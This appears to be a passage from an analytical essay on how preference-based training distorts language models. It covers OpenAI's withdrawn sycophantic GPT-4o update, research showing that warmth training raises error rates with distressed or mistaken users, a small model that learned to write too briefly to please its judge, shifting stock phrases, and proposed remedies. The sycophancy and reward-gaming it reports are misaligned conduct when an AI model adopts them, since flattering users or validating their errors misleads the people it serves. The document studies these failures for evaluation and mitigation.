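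The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, where mentions grew at nearly the same relative rate during training. OpenAI thinks this got worse because some of the model's own answers, including some that mentioned goblins, were reused as examples for later training. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI had to add an instruction about goblins to its coding tool.

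People noticed the goblins because the word is rare. Flattery is harder to notice, and rankings of models may not reveal it. If two rival models both become more flattering and each gains 0.5 in Bradley-Terry strength, their win rates against each other stay the same. Models trained to score well with a citation-based judge could all drift towards the same fashionable research topics. Comparing a new model with an old one would reveal a change, but raters who enjoy flattery would record it as an improvement. The company also needs to measure flattery directly, on the same scale every time.

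### The withdrawal of GPT-4o's update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, more sycophantic. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

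Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on stored prompts, generally looked good. A small number of users who tried the new version also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in tone and style, but none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the test and trial results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the new version.

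The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI clearly saw the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on their ratings will produce more of it, and the result will also score well in a trial that counts those ratings. The expert testers were a better check because they judged something else, although they couldn't say exactly what was wrong.

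OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems of personality or honesty block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, try some updates on volunteers first, and base training more on long-term satisfaction. These are sensible responses, but OpenAI gives no measurements of sycophancy before or after the update in either account. It calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model without the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from that reward.

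### Training models to be warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effect of training only for tone. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer without changing the facts. They then trained Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies.

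The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) includes the rewriting instructions, which call for reassurance, informal language and validation of the user's feelings, as if to a trusted friend. Validating feelings is close to validating beliefs, so these instructions may be riskier than, say, asking for a kind greeting.

The researchers tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warm training added 8.6 percentage points of error on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The gap between warm and original models also depended on what the user said besides the question:

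| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong answer they believed | 11.0 |
| A wrong answer and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract reports error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, well above the average increase of 7.4 points for plain questions. The smaller increase is still serious, because it is about 60% relative to each task's starting point. The largest gaps involve users who are upset or mistaken, which is also worrying because they most need a correct answer.

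Ibrahim and colleagues ran four checks on other explanations:

- The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average gap from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
- Three of the models trained on "cold" rewrites of the same conversations, which were direct and unemotional. Their error rates changed by anything from 3 points worse to 13 points better.
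- Asking a model to be warm in its instructions, without any training, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

The cold training is the best evidence that warmth itself was responsible, but it isn't a neutral control. Cold rewrites are also concise, and practice at giving direct answers might make a model more accurate, which would hide any damage the training itself caused.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added the missing control. They trained three small models on about 16,000 conversations from the same source, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. Both studies tested general knowledge, misconceptions and medicine with the same question sets. Averaging their results on these sets across the three models gives a loss of 6.3 points after training on the original replies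 and 5.9 after training on the warm ones. They conclude that the mismatch between the training data and the tests caused most of the decline.

This objection is strong for small models but not conclusive for large ones. Shi and colleagues' models had about 8 billion parameters, whereas the three models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be cold were much larger and kept their accuracy. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions to test misconceptions and medicine, while Ibrahim and colleagues had the models reply in sentences, where tone can affect the answer more. And Shi and colleagues' test of sycophancy could hardly show a decline, because the original models resisted the user's opinion only 4% to 6% of the time.

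Shi and colleagues also found some evidence against warm training. When they used training data that suited the tests better, warm training did little harm to factual accuracy, but it lowered all three models' scores for honesty under pressure by 9 to 23 points. Training that varied the tone by task lowered two of these scores by 6 and 8 points and raised the third by 20. In a preliminary experiment with one model, rewarding empathy directly also weakened factual recall and honesty. Developers can probably avoid much of this harm by choosing better data and using warmth only where it suits the task, but they should still test for it.

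In *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations*, Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues (2026) asked an ordinary OpenAI speech model 500 medical questions. Adding a remark such as "I'm really scared about this" didn't detectably change its accuracy. They hadn't trained the model to be warmer, so a user's distress may reduce accuracy mainly in models that have had such training. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports that more agreeable role-play characters were more sycophantic in 9 of 13 models. But most models were less sycophantic when playing a character than when playing none, so a friendly persona doesn't always make a model more sycophantic.

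### Training against "AI flavour"

A developer may also train a model on a model judge's choices to make its prose sound less artificial. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, tried this in Chinese, where readers complain of a recognisable "AI flavour". Qian first counted signs of this flavour in 24 model outputs and 86 student essays from China's university entrance exam.

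| Sign | Models | Students |
|---|---|---|
| "Not only... but even more", per 1,000 words | 3.24 | 0.12 |
| Formal connecting words, per 1,000 characters | 7.90 | 3.21 |
| Blank lines between paragraphs, per 1,000 characters | 9.4 | about 0 |

A model can be rewarded for producing fewer of these signs. Qian built a reward from 18 such features, weighted to match a model judge's preferences. On new prompts, the judge preferred the highest-scoring text to the lowest-scoring one only 62.5% of the time, which could have been luck. The judge's explanations also mentioned fluency and factual correctness, which the feature counts didn't cover.

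Qian then trained a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on the judge's choices. The method, direct preference optimisation, makes the chosen text in each pair more likely and the rejected text less likely, without a separate reward model. After training on 89 pairs, the trained model won 18 of 24 comparisons with the original, lost 2 and tied 4, and it stopped repeating itself.

After the model was trained on 240 pairs, half of its texts were 75 characters or shorter, though the prompts asked for about 300. The judge had picked the shorter text in 68% of the training pairs, and the model had learned to be brief. Balancing the lengths across the whole dataset didn't help. Even when the two texts in every pair were within 30 characters of each other, the outputs stayed too short, perhaps because a casual style tends to be brief. Qian caught the problem with a length check chosen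 in advance.

The fix was to add a second training goal that rewards the model for reproducing the chosen texts as well as for avoiding the rejected ones. Giving this goal too much weight restored some length but removed the improvement in style. With a smaller weight, the stock sentence frames disappeared and the model scored 77% against the original, counting each tie as half a win.

This is a modest success. The paper's text gives the repaired model's typical length as 213 characters, but its results table gives 156, about half of what the prompts requested and less than the original model's 237. On the 16 test pairs of similar length, the repaired model scored only 69%. The test covered eight prompts, and the same judge supplied the training choices and the final verdicts, so the result shows that the model learned to write what that judge prefers. Qian acknowledges that nobody has confirmed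 that human readers share the judge's preferences.

### Removing one stock phrase can leave others

Developers of large models seem to have had more success in reducing the best-known signs of AI writing. McGill University cites a count in which GPT-4.1 used em dashes 3.28 times as often as people do. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra used them 88% less often than human writers, according to *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026). Druck works at Graphite, a marketing firm that sells search optimisation, and so has a commercial interest in the subject. But the firm has released its data, which covers 10,000 human articles and 90,000 articles on the same topics by nine models.

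GPT-6 Astra also used a set of words known as signs of AI writing, such as "delve", 29% less often than people did, but it used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often as people. Claude Opus 5 used em dashes about as often as people did, but it used the pattern "less like a... and more like" about 105 times as often.

These habits change with each version. Druck counted about 3,700 overused words and phrases in GPT-6 Astra's articles, slightly more than in those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 45% of the phrases found in either model's writing appeared in both. The older model used "in addition" 14 times as often as the newer one, which used "need not" 17 times as often as the older. The counts don't prove that suppressing old phrases caused the new ones, because much else changed between versions. But a developer who tracked only em dashes would have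 reported a great improvement, even though GPT-6 Astra's overall choice of words is further from human writing than GPT-4.1's was.

A longer list of banned phrases catches more but slows writing. *Antislop* (2025) describes a program that backs up and tries again whenever a model starts to write a banned phrase. The program removed every phrase on its list, but lists of 1,000 to 8,000 phrases slowed writing by 69% to 96%. The same project also trained models to avoid the phrases, and these models write faster than models using the program. It reports that the program did not reduce quality and that the training reduced it very little, but human raters have not yet confirmed this.

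### When a model edits someone else's writing

Habits like these also affect people's own writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after comments from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

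Even when the researchers asked for minimal edits, the models used 31% to 56% fewer pronouns and 40% to 87% more adjectives. Students typically changed such proportions by less than 5%. The edits also changed the meaning. One student wrote that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which no longer fits the student's conclusion.

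The students' own revisions changed their essays in many different directions, while all three models moved the essays towards the same kind of text, which none of the students had written. Comparing the models only with each other would therefore miss most of the change, so a developer also needs to compare them with the students' revisions. The study doesn't show that training on preferences caused this shift, because the researchers tested finished models.

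Asking users how satisfied they are might not reveal the problem either. In a second experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o-mini. Those who relied on it heavily said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as people who had no model. Their essays were also 69% more likely to stay neutral on the question. Participants chose how much to use the model, so some of these differences may come from who chose to rely on it heavily. Even so, satisfaction ratings alone would have given a developer no reason to train the model to preserve users' voices.

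### Remedies

One remedy is to correct the reward before training on it, as Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) do for length, tone and agreement together in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*. While the reward model learns from human choices, their method adds a penalty proportional to the squares of the correlations between its scores and these cues. A second term accounts for how much the two texts in a pair differ on the cues. Ye and colleagues report that this made reward models more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of data and made the models trained with them less dependent on shortcuts.

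Like Arena's style control, the method doesn't account for cues that nobody has listed, and it can remove real merit along with the bias. A company's reply to a bereaved customer should be warmer than its reply to a question about a router, but a reward model that has learned to ignore tone can't distinguish replies with the right warmth from those without it.

Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower correction, which subtracts points only when a reply agrees with a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest deduction that stops training from increasing such agreement. In the example of the flattering letters, the same calculation gives a deduction of 0.5, the size of the unwarranted bonus. They haven't trained a model this way, and doing so would require a reliable detector of agreement. A model trained to score well might learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as by mentioning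 only the facts that suit the user.

They also suggest changing who does the rating. People who rate replies to their own questions may score a reply higher for sharing their mistake, so raters who didn't write the question might produce a less sycophantic reward. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would be easy to try. It matters because Arena and HUMAINE both have people judge their own conversations.

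Making a model less sycophantic can also make it colder. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with an ordinary prompt and with one that told them to put accuracy first. The accuracy prompt made all eight less sycophantic, but seven of them became cold or dismissive significantly more often, and about half of the new failures were severe. A company that scores only sycophancy would see only the improvement, so it should score coldness too.

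The second remedy is a human test whose results are not used in training. Whitehouse and colleagues needed one to discover that their judges had more than doubled the apparent improvement in a model's writing. The phone company could have editors compare each new model's letters with those of a fixed older model, using about 200 pairs to detect a 60% preference reliably. It should also ask the editors what seems wrong, since GPT-4o's testers noticed a problem for which OpenAI had no score. If staff adjust the training until the editors approve, the test will no longer be independent, and the company will need new editors and new letters.

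The third remedy is to rotate the criteria, so that training can't fit a model to one fixed list. Reasoning supports this more than experiments do. Druck's counts show that a list of stock phrases goes out of date within a version or two, and Qian's model learned to produce the one thing the judge rewarded that nobody wanted. But if every criterion changes, the company can't compare this year's scores with last year's. It could keep half the criteria fixed to track drift, draw the other half from recent complaints by customers and editors, and test the model on the new ones before using them in training.
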